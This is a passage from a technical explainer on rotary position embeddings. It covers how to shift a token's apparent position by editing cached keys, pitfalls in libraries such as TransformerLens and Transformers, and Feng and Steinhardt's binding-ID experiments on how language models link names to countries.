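| Gemma | 2.52 | 2.70 | 81.66 | over 100 | 4.1 |
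| Llama-3 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 84.50 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 6.22 | 7.46 | 0.13 |
| Phi-3 | 2.84 | 46.11 | 46.36 | over 100 | 0.13 |

Oka and colleagues conclude that pairs slower than the band contribute little, but the angles suggest only that the rotation of these pairs contributes little. In Llama-3 and Qwen3, the slowest quarter of pairs hardly turns within 4,096 tokens, so removing its rotation hardly changes any score. The pairs stay in the calculation and can still compare content. In Llama-2 and Gemma, the slowest quarter includes pairs that turn by several radians, and removing their rotation ruins the model.

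Phi-3 fits neither account. The slowest-rotating tenth of its dimensions turns by less than 0.02 radians over the passage, yet removing that rotation raises perplexity sixteenfold. Such a small change of angle seems unlikely to do so much damage by itself. Oka and colleagues suspect that the model's block-sparse attention, in which some layers skip parts of the text, contributes to the effect.

They also explain where the band forms. A cosine varies most across positions when it completes about 0.58 of a turn over the training length $L$. This predicts a band near $\theta = 3.66/L$, which is pair 38 in Llama-3 and pair 107 in Gemma. The measured averages are 43 and 117, so the bands form at somewhat lower frequencies than predicted.

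Jonasson proposes a positional use for such pairs. He calls a pair a rotary offset feature if its contribution, computed from the head's average query and average key, stays below its value at offset zero for the whole context length. Such a pair cannot complete a turn, which requires $\theta < 2\pi/L$. Its starting angle must also satisfy

$$0 < \phi < \pi - \frac{L\theta}{2}$$

so that the cosine falls at first and does not climb back to its starting value. In Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, only about 30 per cent of pairs are slow enough. Yet 92 to 97 per cent of those with unusually long average keys are among them.

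In the Phi-1 head with short-range attention, for example, removing pair 12 raises the scores of all tokens up to 50 positions back by nearly the same amount. The softmax cancels a shift shared by all scores, so attention within a short prompt barely changes. At certain longer distances, the faster pairs come back into phase, and the head would attend to tokens there if pair 12 did not lower their scores. A slow pair can therefore seem irrelevant to position when tested only on short prompts, even if it controls attention in long ones.

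### Separating capacity from use

To state which part of a score a position intervention can change, let $q$ and $k$ be the unrotated query and key. The score is then

$$s_{mn} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\Big[\underbrace{q^{\top}k}_{\text{position-free}} + \underbrace{q^{\top}\big(R(n-m)-I\big)k}_{\text{position-dependent}}\Big]$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The position-free term is the score that the same query and key would have at offset zero. A position intervention changes only the other term, which still depends on content, since it contains $q$ and $k$.

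Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, turns this split into a measure called $\rho$. It compares the two terms using only a head's query and key matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so it requires no prompts:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{r \in D} \frac{\|W_Q^{\top}(R(-r)-I)W_K\|^2}{\|W_Q^{\top}W_K\|^2}$$

Here $D$ contains the offsets 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length, and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If $\rho$ is zero, no input can make the head's scores depend on position at those offsets. If $\rho$ is large, the head can respond to position but may not do so on a given prompt, for example because the hidden states hardly vary in the directions where the rotation matters.

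Bento tested the measure on induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence. If "A B" appeared earlier and the text now ends in "A", an induction head can find the earlier "B" because a previous-token head in an earlier layer has recorded in its hidden state that "A" came before it. This search matches content, so it should need little rotation. In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between $\rho$ and a head's induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads in each model were all among the lowest 7 to 30 per cent of heads by $\rho$. Many other heads also have low values, so the measure can only narrow a search for induction heads.

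A low $\rho$ can also mislead in principle. If all keys in a head are alike, the position-free term is the same for every key, and the softmax cancels it. A large shared term would therefore lower $\rho$ without making attention less positional. Bento acknowledges that $\rho$ is sensitive to shared terms, but expects training to discourage large ones because training penalises large weights.

### Moving a key by five tokens

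An invented previous-token head can show what these differences imply for the prompt about Alice and Bob. The head has 64 pairs, a base of 10,000 and identical keys. It uses only its fastest 16 pairs, all equally, and its highest score is 20. When it processes "Thailand" at position 8, the preceding "in" at position 7 scores 20 and gets a weight of 0.84. "Thailand" itself and "lives" at position 6 each score 17.6 and get a weight of 0.08.

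Such a head copies from whatever token appears to be at offset 1. If the experimenter changes the apparent position of the "in" at position 7 to 2, its offset grows from 1 to 6, its score drops to −0.4 and its weight falls to almost zero. "Thailand" and "lives" then get about 0.5 each. If the experimenter instead moves the first "in" from position 2 to position 7, it ties with the real preceding token and each gets 0.46.

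Another hypothetical head matches content using only the slowest 16 pairs, again with a highest score of 20. The "Bob" in the question gives the earlier "Bob" a weight of 0.84. Moving the earlier key from position 5 to position 0 turns these pairs by at most 0.005 radians, which changes the score by no more than 0.04 and the weight by less than 0.01. Moving it 5,000 tokens would turn the fastest of these pairs by 5 radians and could destroy the match.

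Real heads can fall between these extremes. After a five-token move, Gemma's apostrophe head should attend to the opening marker instead of the apostrophe, even though much of its score comes from a slowly rotating pair. A content-matching head can also be affected by moves in an earlier head. An induction head barely responds when its own keys move by five tokens, but those keys depend on what a previous-token head copied. Moving a key in the previous-token head can change what it copies, and therefore the keys that the induction head matches against.

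## How to change a token's apparent position

A position intervention changes only the position number that sets the rotation of a token's key, query or both, and leaves the token's hidden state unchanged. Feng and Steinhardt describe a processed context as a set of pairs $(p, Z_p)$, where $Z_p$ is the stack of hidden states across all layers for the token at position $p$. The intervention replaces $(p, Z_p)$ with $(p', Z_p)$.

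In a single attention score, let $x_n$ be the hidden state of an earlier token at index $n$, and $x_m$ that of a later token at index $m$. The model normally rotates the earlier token's key by $R(n)$. The experimenter uses $R(n^*)$ instead, where $n^*$ is the new apparent position, and the score becomes

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,(R(m)W_Q x_m)^{\top}(R(n^*)W_K x_n) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,x_m^{\top}W_Q^{\top}R(n^*-m)W_K x_n$$

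If "Thailand" moves from position 8 to position 3 in the prompt about Alice and Bob, its offset from the final question mark grows from 6 to 11. Its unrotated key and its value stay the same.

Experimenters can change a token's apparent position in a model with rotary embeddings because the rotation is the last step before the dot product, and they know its angle and can reverse it. GPT-2 has no such step. It adds a position vector to the token embedding, and once its layers have processed that vector, experimenters know of no vector they could subtract to remove the position and leave the rest of the representation intact.

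Editing positions can create a context that no prompt could produce. After the move, "France" and "Thailand" are both at position 3 and nothing is at position 8, whereas an ordinary prompt has exactly one token at each position. Swapping the two countries' positions avoids both problems, but the result still matches no prompt, because the hidden state of "Thailand" can contain information from all of Alice's sentence, which came before it. In an ordinary prompt, a token at position 3 has only three tokens before it.

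### Moving a stored key

Software for running language models usually stores the keys and values of past tokens in a key-value (KV) cache, so that the model doesn't recompute them for every new token. Hugging Face's *Caching* explains that this works because later tokens never change the representation of an earlier one. The cache is also convenient for position interventions, because an experimenter can process the context once, edit the stored keys and then run only the question.

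The stored keys may already include a rotation. Jifeng Wu (2026), in *How the KV Cache Works in HuggingFace Transformers*, follows the code for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. It rotates each key first and stores it afterwards, so the cache entry for a key at position 7 is $R(7)k$. To move that key to position 12, the experimenter has to undo the old rotation and apply the new one:

$$R(12)\,R(7)^{-1}\big(R(7)k\big) = R(5)\,R(7)k = R(12)k$$

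The right multiplier is $R(5)$, the rotation for the difference between the positions. Multiplying by $R(12)$ would put the key at position 19.

In this example, the query and key each have one coordinate pair, which rotates by 0.5 radians per token. Both are $(1, 0)$ before rotation, and the query is at position 14.

| Key | Total angle (radians) | Rotated key | Dot product with the query |
|---|---|---|---|
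| As stored, at position 7 | 3.5 | (−0.936, −0.351) | −0.936 |
| Multiplied by $R(5)$ | 6.0 | (0.960, −0.279) | 0.540 |
| Multiplied by $R(12)$ | 9.5 | (−0.997, −0.075) | −0.801 |

The correct edit turns a strongly negative score into a positive one, while the wrong edit hardly changes the score. An experimenter who makes the wrong edit could therefore mistakenly conclude that the head is insensitive to position.

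Engineers use the same operation to reuse caches. *KVBoost* (2026) gives the example of moving a key cached at position 50 to position 1,050, which requires a correction of $R(1000)$. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* (2026) applies the operation to a cache after most tokens have been dropped, moving the remaining keys to positions closer together and leaving the value vectors unchanged.

For an interpretability experiment, the whole procedure is:

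1. Run the model on the context, here "Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Thailand.", and keep the cache.
2. Find out whether the cache contains rotated keys, which entries form pairs, and which frequencies each layer uses.
3. Calculate the shift $\delta = n^* - n$.
4. In every layer and head that the experiment covers, replace each pair $(x, y)$ of the token's stored key with $(x\cos\delta\theta_i - y\sin\delta\theta_i,\; x\sin\delta\theta_i + y\cos\delta\theta_i)$.
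5. Leave the values, the order of the cache and the causal mask unchanged.
6. Run the question with its usual position numbers, and compare the logits with those from the unedited cache.

If the cache contains unrotated keys and the experimenter's code does the whole rotation, the angle in step 4 uses $n^*$ in place of $\delta$. If the library will still rotate the edited key for position $n$, the shift remains $\delta$. In Qwen3-0.6B, moving one token in every layer means rotating 224 vectors, because each of the 28 layers stores 8 keys per token.

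To move a whole phrase, the experimenter applies the same shift to each of its tokens, which preserves the offsets between them. *Adaptive Visual KV Cache Reuse for Efficient Multi-Turn Iterative Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) does this with image tokens that are reused later in a conversation. The method stores unrotated keys and rotates them once for each reuse, which should prevent rounding errors from building up over repeated moves.

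### Four edits that are easy to confuse

A researcher who reports moving "Thailand" to position 3 could have changed its key alone, changed its query and key, passed new position numbers to the whole model, or rewritten the prompt. These edits can have different effects.

Suppose a head in layer 3 copies information from the token three places back. In the original prompt, it copies "Alice" into the hidden state of "France" and "Bob" into that of "Thailand". A later head answers the question by finding the country whose hidden state contains "Bob". The table assumes that the model recomputes its hidden states after each edit.

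| Edit | Position of the key of "Thailand" | Position of its query | Name that the head copies into "Thailand" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | Bob |
| Key only, in every layer | 3 | 8 | Bob |
| Query and key, in layer 3 only | 3 in layer 3, otherwise 8 | 3 in layer 3, otherwise 8 | Alice |
| New position number for the whole forward pass | 3 | 3 | Alice |
| The two statements change places in the text | 3 | 3 | Bob |

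When only the key moves, the query of "Thailand" stays at position 8 and still attends to "Bob" at position 5. Later tokens attend to "Thailand" as though it were at position 3. The token's own query and key are now five positions apart, so a head that normally attends to the current token, such as head 5 in Gemma's first layer, might no longer do so.

Moving the token's query along with its key keeps its offset from itself at zero but changes its offset from every earlier token. In layer 3, "Thailand" now attends to position 0 and copies "Alice". The experimenter can make this edit in only one layer.

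Giving a token a new position number for the whole forward pass changes its query and key in every layer. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the caller can supply position numbers through the `position_ids` argument. Wu shows that the Qwen3 code turns these numbers into cosines and sines once, before the first layer, and that all 28 layers use the result. An experimenter who wants to edit only selected layers therefore has to change the rotation inside those layers. The function that builds the causal mask also receives `position_ids`, so it is worth checking that the mask still follows the sequence index after the edit.

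In the example, both countries end up with "Alice" in their hidden states, and the later head has no match for "Bob". Also giving "France" position 8 would not fix this. Its query would then target position 5, where "Bob" is, but "France" has sequence index 3, so the mask prevents it from attending to index 5.

Only the rewritten prompt, "Bob lives in Thailand. Alice lives in France.", changes the sequence index of "Thailand". The head copies "Bob" from position 0 and the model answers correctly. But, like any rewrite, this one changes more than the position number.

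### Frozen and recomputed states

Whether the context's hidden states can respond to an edit matters as much as which vectors the experimenter rotates. Feng and Steinhardt froze them. Let $\pi_j$ be the apparent position of context token $j$. In any layer, a question token at index $t$ then computes

$$s_{tj} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\,q_t^{\top}R(\pi_j - t)\,k_j, \qquad o_t = \sum_{j \le t}\alpha_{tj}v_j$$

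Each context token's $k_j$ and $v_j$ come from frozen hidden states, so changing $\pi_j$ affects the context's contribution only through the rotation in the first formula. The question token attends more or less to the moved key, and its weights on the other tokens adjust. This changes its hidden state, and so its queries in later layers. Any change in the answer must start with a question token attending differently to a moved key.

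Freezing also makes moving a context token's key alone equivalent to moving its query and key together. The model has already computed attention for the context tokens, so it never uses their queries again.

In the example, the frozen state of "Thailand" already contains "Bob". Moving its key to position 3 for the question would barely disturb a later head that matches the name, so the model would still answer "Thailand". This would be good evidence that the last step of the answer does not depend on the country's position. But it would not show that position is irrelevant to the task, since the layer-3 head needed the offset to copy the right name.

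Recomputing the states would reveal that dependence, but the result would be harder to interpret because the edit could change many heads at once. If the model answered incorrectly, an experimenter could not tell from the answer which head was responsible. The experimenter can narrow down the cause by editing a single layer and then recomputing the states, or by freezing all tokens except one.

Software for reusing caches also separates rotating keys from recomputing hidden states. The system in *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) takes stored keys from a passage that was processed alone and rotates them to match the passage's position in a new prompt. It then recomputes the hidden states of selected tokens, because the stored states contain no information from the prompt's other passages. *Compression Does Not End at Selection* keeps the hidden states from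 the original context, so its edit is close to a frozen position intervention.

### Patching a hidden state or a rotated key

Activation patching can also change a token's apparent position, sometimes by accident. If an experimenter patches a hidden state from index 10 of one run into index 8 of another, the model multiplies it by the key matrix and rotates the result by $R(8)$, so the patched token takes the recipient's position. If the experimenter instead copies the rotated key from the cache, that key is $R(10)k$ and still encodes position 10.

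For example, the source prompt "Today, Alice lives in France. Bob lives in Peru. Where does Bob live?" has two extra tokens at the start, which put "Peru" at index 10. Patching the hidden state of "Peru" into the place of "Thailand" puts the resulting key six positions before the target prompt's question mark, as it was for "Thailand". Patching the rotated key of "Peru" instead gives an offset of only four, so any change in the answer could come from the different country or from the shorter distance. Multiplying the patched key by $R(-2)$ restores the offset to six, which rules out the shorter distance as a cause. The value needs no correction because RoPE does not rotate it.

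The effect of a swap within a prompt also depends on whether the experimenter swaps cache entries or hidden states. If the experimenter swaps the cached keys and values of "France" and "Thailand" together, each key keeps the rotation for its original position. The question tokens then add up the same weighted values in a different order, so the output is identical apart from rounding. If the experimenter instead swaps the countries' frozen hidden states in every layer, the model computes new keys with the rotations for the positions they were moved to. For the question tokens, this is equivalent to swapping the countries' apparent positions.

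### Keys before and after rotation in current software

Libraries differ in whether they store keys before or after rotation. Hugging Face's page on caching gives the dimensions of the stored keys but doesn't specify whether they have been rotated, so a researcher has to check the model's code.

*Coverage for transformer_lens/components/abstract_attention.py* (2026) contains the attention code of TransformerLens, a library for interpretability experiments, as of May 2026. The code has hooks, which are named points where an experimenter can read or replace a vector while the model runs. `hook_k` gives access to keys before rotation, and `hook_rot_k` gives access to them afterward. Unlike the Qwen3 code in Transformers, TransformerLens caches keys before rotation. It rotates all of them again on every pass, using position numbers taken from their places in the cache and adjusted for padding.

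An experimenter can move a key from position 7 to position 12 by multiplying it by $R(5)$ at either `hook_rot_k` or `hook_k`. At `hook_rot_k`, the library has already rotated the key to $R(7)k$, so the result is $R(12)k$. At `hook_k`, the library applies $R(7)$ afterwards, and the two rotations again add up to $R(12)$. Using `hook_k` fails in models such as Qwen3, which normalise each key between the two hooks. Normalisation scales each entry by its own learned factor, so rotating before scaling gives a different vector from rotating after scaling.

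Hook names also depend on the TransformerLens version. *The Hook System* describes the interface with names like `hook_k` as legacy. The newer default uses different names, but a compatibility mode restores the old ones.

A token's place in the cache may also differ from its sequence index. According to Hugging Face's *Cache strategies*, the cache stops growing in layers that attend only to a limited window, such as those in Mistral and Gemma 2. New tokens then push out old ones. If such a layer has kept the last 4,096 of 5,000 tokens, cache entry 7 belongs to the token at index 911.

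### Implementation errors

To check the edit, the experimenter can move a key from position 7 to position 12 and compare it, entry by entry, with the key the library produces when given the same unrotated key and position number 12. Comparing only the key's length before and after the edit would miss several mistakes that leave the key with the right length but the wrong direction. Testing a shift of zero would also miss mistakes, because $R(0)$ leaves the key unchanged even if the code is wrong elsewhere.

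The test would catch an error in the sign of the angle. Using $n - n^*$ instead of $n^* - n$ moves the key from position 7 to position 2. Queries and keys both rotate forward, and the dot product takes the difference between their positions. A related mistake is to rotate keys backward to produce that difference, which would make the score depend on the sum of the positions.

It is just as easy to pair the wrong entries. Rotating the first pair of the key $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ by 5 radians gives $(0.284, -0.959, 0, 0)$ in the interleaved layout and $(0.284, 0, -0.959, 0)$ in the split layout. TransformerLens sets the layout with `rotary_adjacent_pairs`, while vLLM and FlashInfer, two libraries for running models quickly, use the flags `is_neox_style` and `is_neox`, respectively.

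The same model can use different layouts in different implementations. In *Is LLaMA rotary embedding implementation correct?*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, one participant points out that the script for converting Meta's LLaMA weights rearranges them to suit the split layout. A rotation function written for Meta's original code would therefore rotate the wrong pairs of dimensions in keys from the converted model.

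Frequencies can differ from layer to layer. In Gemma 3, according to the TransformerLens code, layers with local attention use a base of 10,000 and those with global attention use 1 million. A pair halfway down the list turns by 0.01 radians per token in the local layers and by 0.001 in the global ones, so the two kinds of layer need different $R(5)$ matrices. The 4-billion-parameter version also slows the global frequencies by a factor of eight, and Llama 3.1 uses NTK-by-parts. TransformerLens may use the wrong frequencies in local layers when a text is too long for the precomputed table of angles, because its May 2026 code then rebuilds the table with the global base in every layer.

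Dynamic scaling changes the frequencies, which also affects stored keys, as a vLLM forum user points out in *Issue with DynamicYaRN and Key-Value Cache Reuse in vLLM*. If a pair's frequency was $\theta_i$ when the software stored the key and is now $\theta_i'$, the required turn is $n^*\theta_i' - n\theta_i$ instead of $\delta\theta_i$. This turn isn't zero even when the token keeps its position.

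YaRN's scaling constant causes a different error. TransformerLens multiplies the stored cosines and sines by this constant, so a rotated key already includes it. If the experimenter uses the same table for the second rotation, the key is multiplied by the constant twice. With the fourfold extension of LLaMA described earlier, this would make every score for the moved key 14 per cent too large in magnitude. This error changes the key's length, so checking the length would help catch it.

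Some rotary functions overwrite their input. The rotary operation in vLLM replaces the query and key in memory with their rotated versions, and Modular's *rope_k_cache* writes the rotated key back to the cache. For a token at position 7, a variable that contained $k$ before the call contains $R(7)k$ afterwards. If code then applies $R(12)$ to that variable, the key ends up at position 19.

Numerical precision matters for long texts. The 16-bit format bfloat16, which many models use, cannot represent every whole number above 256. Position 257 becomes 256, so two neighbouring tokens would get the same rotation. The Qwen3 code avoids this by converting position numbers to 32-bit format before computing the angles, and an experimenter's own rotation function should do the same.

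### Fractional and learned positions

Moving a key to a fractional position, for example from 7 to 7.5, multiplies it by $R(0.5)$, which turns a pair with a frequency of 1 radian per token by half a radian. An experimenter can use this to move a token gradually and see where the model's answer changes. The Qwen3 code converts position numbers to floating point before calculating the angles, so that step doesn't require integers. TransformerLens looks up its cosines and sines in a table with one row per whole-number position, so a fractional move needs a separate rotation function.

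In a 2026 experiment, small transformers learned the spacing between token positions during training. The models had six layers and about 6.4 million parameters, and processed English and Chinese Wikipedia one byte at a time. Standard RoPE increases the position number by 1 at each token. In these models, a small additional network used each token's vector to compute a positive increment to add instead. A token's position was the running total of these increments, and RoPE's usual rotation used that total. All increments started near 1, so any departure from ordinary spacing came from training.

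In one version, all layers shared the same increments, which averaged 0.79 for lowercase English letters, 1.05 for spaces, 2.12 for line breaks and 2.90 for the marker between documents. Text on either side of a boundary was therefore further apart in position than in bytes.

Another version had a separate increment for each layer. The experimenter capped the increments at 10 because they otherwise tended to grow very large. The increment could depend only on the current byte in the first layer, but it could also depend on context in later layers. To test whether these later layers grouped the words of a name, the experimenter compared the increment at the space in phrases such as "New York" with the increment at the space in "York New". From the third layer on, the increment was smaller for the correct order in 66 to 78 per cent of comparisons. The model computed this increment before processing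 the second word, so the increment must have depended on how predictable the continuation was. Made-up names did not show the effect.

The learned spacing made almost no difference to how well the models predicted text, and the exact increments varied when the experimenter retrained the layer-by-layer version. The increments are therefore weak evidence about what positional information a model needs. These models also had fractional positions throughout training, so their success does not show that a standard model, trained only on whole-number offsets, would process a key at position 7.5 normally.

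## Swapping positions to test how models bind names to facts

Feng and Steinhardt used position interventions to study how a model keeps track of which fact belongs to which person. Their main task is a slightly harder version of the prompt about Alice and Bob. The context is "Alice lives in the capital city of France ..." After a question about where Bob lives, the model has to complete "Bob lives in the city of" with "Bangkok", which doesn't appear in the prompt.

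A model can learn in training that Bangkok is the capital of Thailand and store this in its weights. But where a person named Bob lives changes from prompt to prompt, so the model has to get this from the context and link "Bob" to "Thailand" rather than to "France". Feng and Steinhardt call this the binding problem. Psychologists use the same term for the question of how people recognise which features belong to which object.

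### The identifier hypothesis

Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model marks each name and its country with the same abstract identifier, called a binding ID. The hidden states of "Alice" and "France" both contain identifier 0, while those of "Bob" and "Thailand" both contain identifier 1. The identifier doesn't depend on the words, so "Carol" and "Peru" would get 0 if they came first. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose identifier matches Bob's.

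In the paper's notation, $\Gamma_E(e,k)$ is the hidden state of a name $e$ with identifier $k$, and $\Gamma_A(a,k)$ is that of a country $a$ with identifier $k$. Under the hypothesis, nothing else in these states affects the answer.

The model could also make the link by finding "Bob" in the context and then attending to the token seven places later. Or an early layer could copy "Bob" into the hidden state of "Thailand", which Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding. The table gives the answer each account predicts when the experimenter edits the context and asks where Alice lives.

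| What links "Alice" to "France" | Replace the state of "France" with that of "Peru" from a prompt about Carol | Swap the positions of "France" and "Thailand" |
|---|---|---|
| A shared identifier | Lima | Paris |
| A copy of "Alice" in the state of "France" | No country matches Alice | Paris |
| The position of "France" relative to "Alice" | Lima | Bangkok |

Replacing the state cannot show whether a model uses identifiers or positions, and swapping positions leaves open whether it uses identifiers or direct binding. Feng and Steinhardt argue informally that a model must use identifiers if it behaves as predicted in both tests.

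### Replacing names and countries

They ran most of their experiments on LLaMA-30b, using 100 contexts that each had two single-token names and two single-token countries. They found that the token after a name also carried information about the name's pair, so they treated the name and that token as one unit.

In the replacement test, the researchers replaced the hidden states of a name, a country or both in one context with the corresponding states from a second context. They kept the states of the other context tokens frozen. After they replaced the first country, the model gave high probability to the new country's capital when asked about the first name, and its answer for the second name stayed the same. When they replaced both members of the first pair, the model associated the new name with the new country. When asked about the old name, whose states had been removed, it gave all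 the candidates roughly equal probabilities.

Feng and Steinhardt call this property factorizability. It is evidence against direct binding in this task, because the state of "Peru" came from a context about somebody else and still worked as Alice's country.

Saravanan, Tapaswi and Gandhi (2025), in *Investigating Mechanisms for In-Context Vision Language Binding*, found the same property in models that process images and text. One of their pictures showed a green sphere and a red cube, and the text said what the green and red objects each contained. They replaced the hidden states for the sphere's part of the image with those of another shape. The model then assigned the sphere's item to the new shape, even when the new shape's colour did not match the text.

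### Moving the names past each other

For the position test, Feng and Steinhardt left the hidden states alone and changed only the positions used in the rotation. Let $X_0$ and $X_1$ be the original positions of the two names. At each step they moved the first name to $x$ and the second by the same distance in the opposite direction:

$$X_0 \to x, \qquad X_1 \to X_1 - (x - X_0), \qquad x = X_0, X_0+1, \dots, X_1$$

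"Alice" starts at position 0 and "Bob" at position 9, counting each word or punctuation mark as one token. After one step they are at 1 and 8, after four steps at 4 and 5, and after nine steps they have swapped places. The countries start at 7 and 16, and in a separate run they moved past each other in the same way.

If position carried all the binding information, the answers would switch completely by the last step. With the countries swapped, for example, a model that attends to the token seven places after "Bob" would attend to "France" and answer "Paris". Feng and Steinhardt measured the average log probability of the answers at every step. Moving the names changed almost nothing. Moving the countries had a small, gradual effect. A country's capital became more probable as the country moved later in the context, whichever name the question was about.

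The experiment supports position independence only over short distances. A nine-token swap would disrupt a head that picks out a country at a fixed offset, but it would hardly affect a head that matches content using slow pairs, as with the five-token move described earlier.

### Exchanging the identifiers

The hypothesis also predicts that exchanging the identifiers, with the positions left as they were, should reverse the answers. To test this, Feng and Steinhardt assumed that a hidden state is the sum of a vector for the word and a vector for the identifier:

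$$\Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Subtracting $\Gamma_A(a,0)$ from $\Gamma_A(a,1)$ cancels the word's vector and leaves the difference between the identifiers, $\Delta_A = b_A(1) - b_A(0)$. They estimated this difference by subtracting the first country's state from the second's and averaging over 500 samples. Then they added $\Delta_A$ to the state of the first country and subtracted it from the state of the second. If the sum describes the states well, "France" now has identifier 1 and "Thailand" has identifier 0. They did the same for names with a separate difference vector.

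The next table shows how often the model still gave the original answer.

| Edit | Question about the first name | Question about the second name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Exchange the countries' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Exchange the names' identifiers | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Exchange both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Add and subtract a random vector of the same length (countries) | 0.98 | 1.00 |

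The accuracy measure compares only the two answers in the context, so guessing would give 0.5. An accuracy of 0.03 means the model gave the other answer 97 per cent of the time. Swapping both sets of identifiers restored the original answers, because each name again had the same identifier as its country. Random vectors had almost no effect, so the reversal depends on the direction of the change and not just its size.

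In this experiment, exchanging the identifiers reversed the model's answers, even though the positions still corresponded to the original ones. Exchanging only the positions in the other experiment did not reverse the answers, so the model's answers matched the identifiers in both cases. The sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable because one experiment reports log probabilities and the other accuracy.

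Another of their experiments, designed to study the geometry of the identifiers, showed that the positions used in the rotation were not enough for the model to match names with countries when both pairs had the same identifier. Working with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA to save computation, they subtracted the difference vectors from the second pair, so that both pairs had identifier 0. Accuracy fell to chance, even though every token kept its normal position.

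They then gave the pairs new identifiers, which were combinations of the difference vectors for the second and third pairs in longer contexts. Accuracy stayed near 50 per cent when the two new identifiers were close together, but was consistently high when they were far apart, including for combinations with negative coefficients. The model can apparently use a continuous range of identifiers, as long as they differ enough from each other.

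*A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which also uses average differences, warns that such estimates may understate a mechanism that stores identifiers nonlinearly or changes them from layer to layer. This is a smaller worry here because the edits reversed nearly every answer.

### Why later countries became more probable

Feng and Steinhardt call the gradual trend for countries a position-dependent bias, and do not count it as evidence against position independence. A simple model shows why the distinction is reasonable. Suppose that the log probability of a country's capital is the sum of three terms:

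- $\beta$, which depends on the country's position but not on the name in the question;
- $\mu$, a bonus if the country's identifier matches the name's;
- $\nu$, a bonus if the country's position matches the name's.

In the original context, the right country gets both bonuses. After the countries swap positions, the right one gets $\mu$ and the wrong one gets $\nu$. The log probability of the right answer minus that of the wrong answer, averaged over the questions about both names, is $\mu + \nu$ before the swap and $\mu - \nu$ after it. The $\beta$ terms cancel because each country is right once and wrong once.

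Binding by position would therefore change the average, while a general preference for later countries would not. If position carried all the binding information, $\mu$ would be zero and the average would change sign. Feng and Steinhardt did not estimate these terms, but a change in $\beta$ would produce a trend in which a later country becomes more probable for both questions.

One of their two reasons for treating the trend as a bias is that RoPE reduces attention to distant tokens, which could favour the later country when the model chooses between them. RoPE does not require heads to behave this way, as the dispute over decay shows, but they can learn to. A preference for late answers can also arise without RoPE. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found one in GPT-3, which adds position vectors to its input as GPT-2 does. On a fact-recall test with four worked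 examples in the prompt, the model repeated the answers from the first two examples about 8 percentage points too often, and those from the third and fourth 14 and 16 points too often. In LLaMA-30b, however, at least part of the preference depends on the rotation, because the experiment changed nothing else.

The other reason is that one can correct for the trend without knowing the right answers. Feng and Steinhardt describe two corrections.

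#### Median calibration

The first correction subtracts each country's typical log probability. Let $\Phi_{kl}$ be the log probability of the capital of country $l$ when the question is about name $k$, and let $m_l$ be its median over all contexts and both names. The corrected value is

$$\tilde{\Phi}_{kl} = \Phi_{kl} - m_l$$

and the model's answer is the country with the higher corrected value. Here is an invented example with a single context, where the median of the two values is just their average.

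| | Paris | Bangkok |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Alice | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Question about Bob | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Median | −2.0 | −0.55 |
| Alice, corrected | +1.0 | −0.25 |
| Bob, corrected | −1.0 | +0.25 |

Before correction, "Bangkok" has the higher log probability both times, so accuracy is 50 per cent. The correction makes both answers right. The procedure cannot create binding information that the model lacks, because the corrected values would all be zero if the log probabilities did not depend on the name in the question.

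Feng and Steinhardt credit the method to Zhao and colleagues, whose own contextual calibration estimates the bias from an input with no content, such as "N/A". In one example, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 62 per cent chance of being a positive film review, and the correction rescales the probabilities to make this 50 per cent. The median method needs no such input, but it requires each country to be the right answer equally often, as it is when the experimenter asks about both names in every context.

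Calibrated accuracy can also hide a partial contribution from position. In the simple model above, accuracy stays at 100 per cent after the swap as long as $\mu$ is greater than $\nu$. Plots of log probability, which Feng and Steinhardt used for the position experiment, can reveal an effect too small to change the accuracy.

#### Giving the countries one position

The second correction sets all the countries to the same apparent position. This gives their keys the same rotation, so any remaining difference between their attention scores must come from the unrotated keys. If the model still answers correctly, it does not need the rotation to tell the countries apart. This would be a more direct test than the swap, but Feng and Steinhardt present it only as a way to limit the bias and give no separate accuracy for it. The correction also puts several tokens at one position, which no ordinary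 prompt does.

Either correction is appropriate for finding out which country the model has linked to a name, but the uncorrected probabilities matter for predicting what the model will write, and position affects those.

### Other tasks and an exception

In the capitals task, a name and its country are always in the same sentence, so the identifiers might reflect only sentence structure. Feng and Steinhardt therefore also used contexts such as "Alice and Bob live in the capital cities of France and Thailand respectively." They repeated the position and replacement experiments with these contexts and on three other tasks, in which the model matched people with foods, colours with shapes, and people with occupations described in short biographies. Replacing an attribute failed for the biographies, they argue, because they had replaced only the first token of a description many tokens long.

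Feng and Steinhardt tested the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on a harder task that required another step of reasoning. The context said that Elizabeth lived in the capital of France, the question added that the person living in Paris liked tan, and the model had to name Elizabeth's favourite colour. They report that all their findings held, including position independence, although they tested only positions near the original and swapped ones. The unedited model was right 73 per cent of the time for one name and 79 per cent for the other. Exchanging identifiers reduced its accuracy to between 24 and 28 per cent. If the model chooses between two answers, a perfect reversal would give 27 and 21 per cent, so the edit came close to a perfect reversal.

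Exchanging identifiers also worked when each statement joined three terms, as in "Carol from Italy likes arts". Accuracy fell from 1.00 to at most 0.03 for all six ways of choosing which terms to give and which to ask for. The edits were more effective in larger models across the LLaMA models and Pythia, another family of language models that use RoPE.

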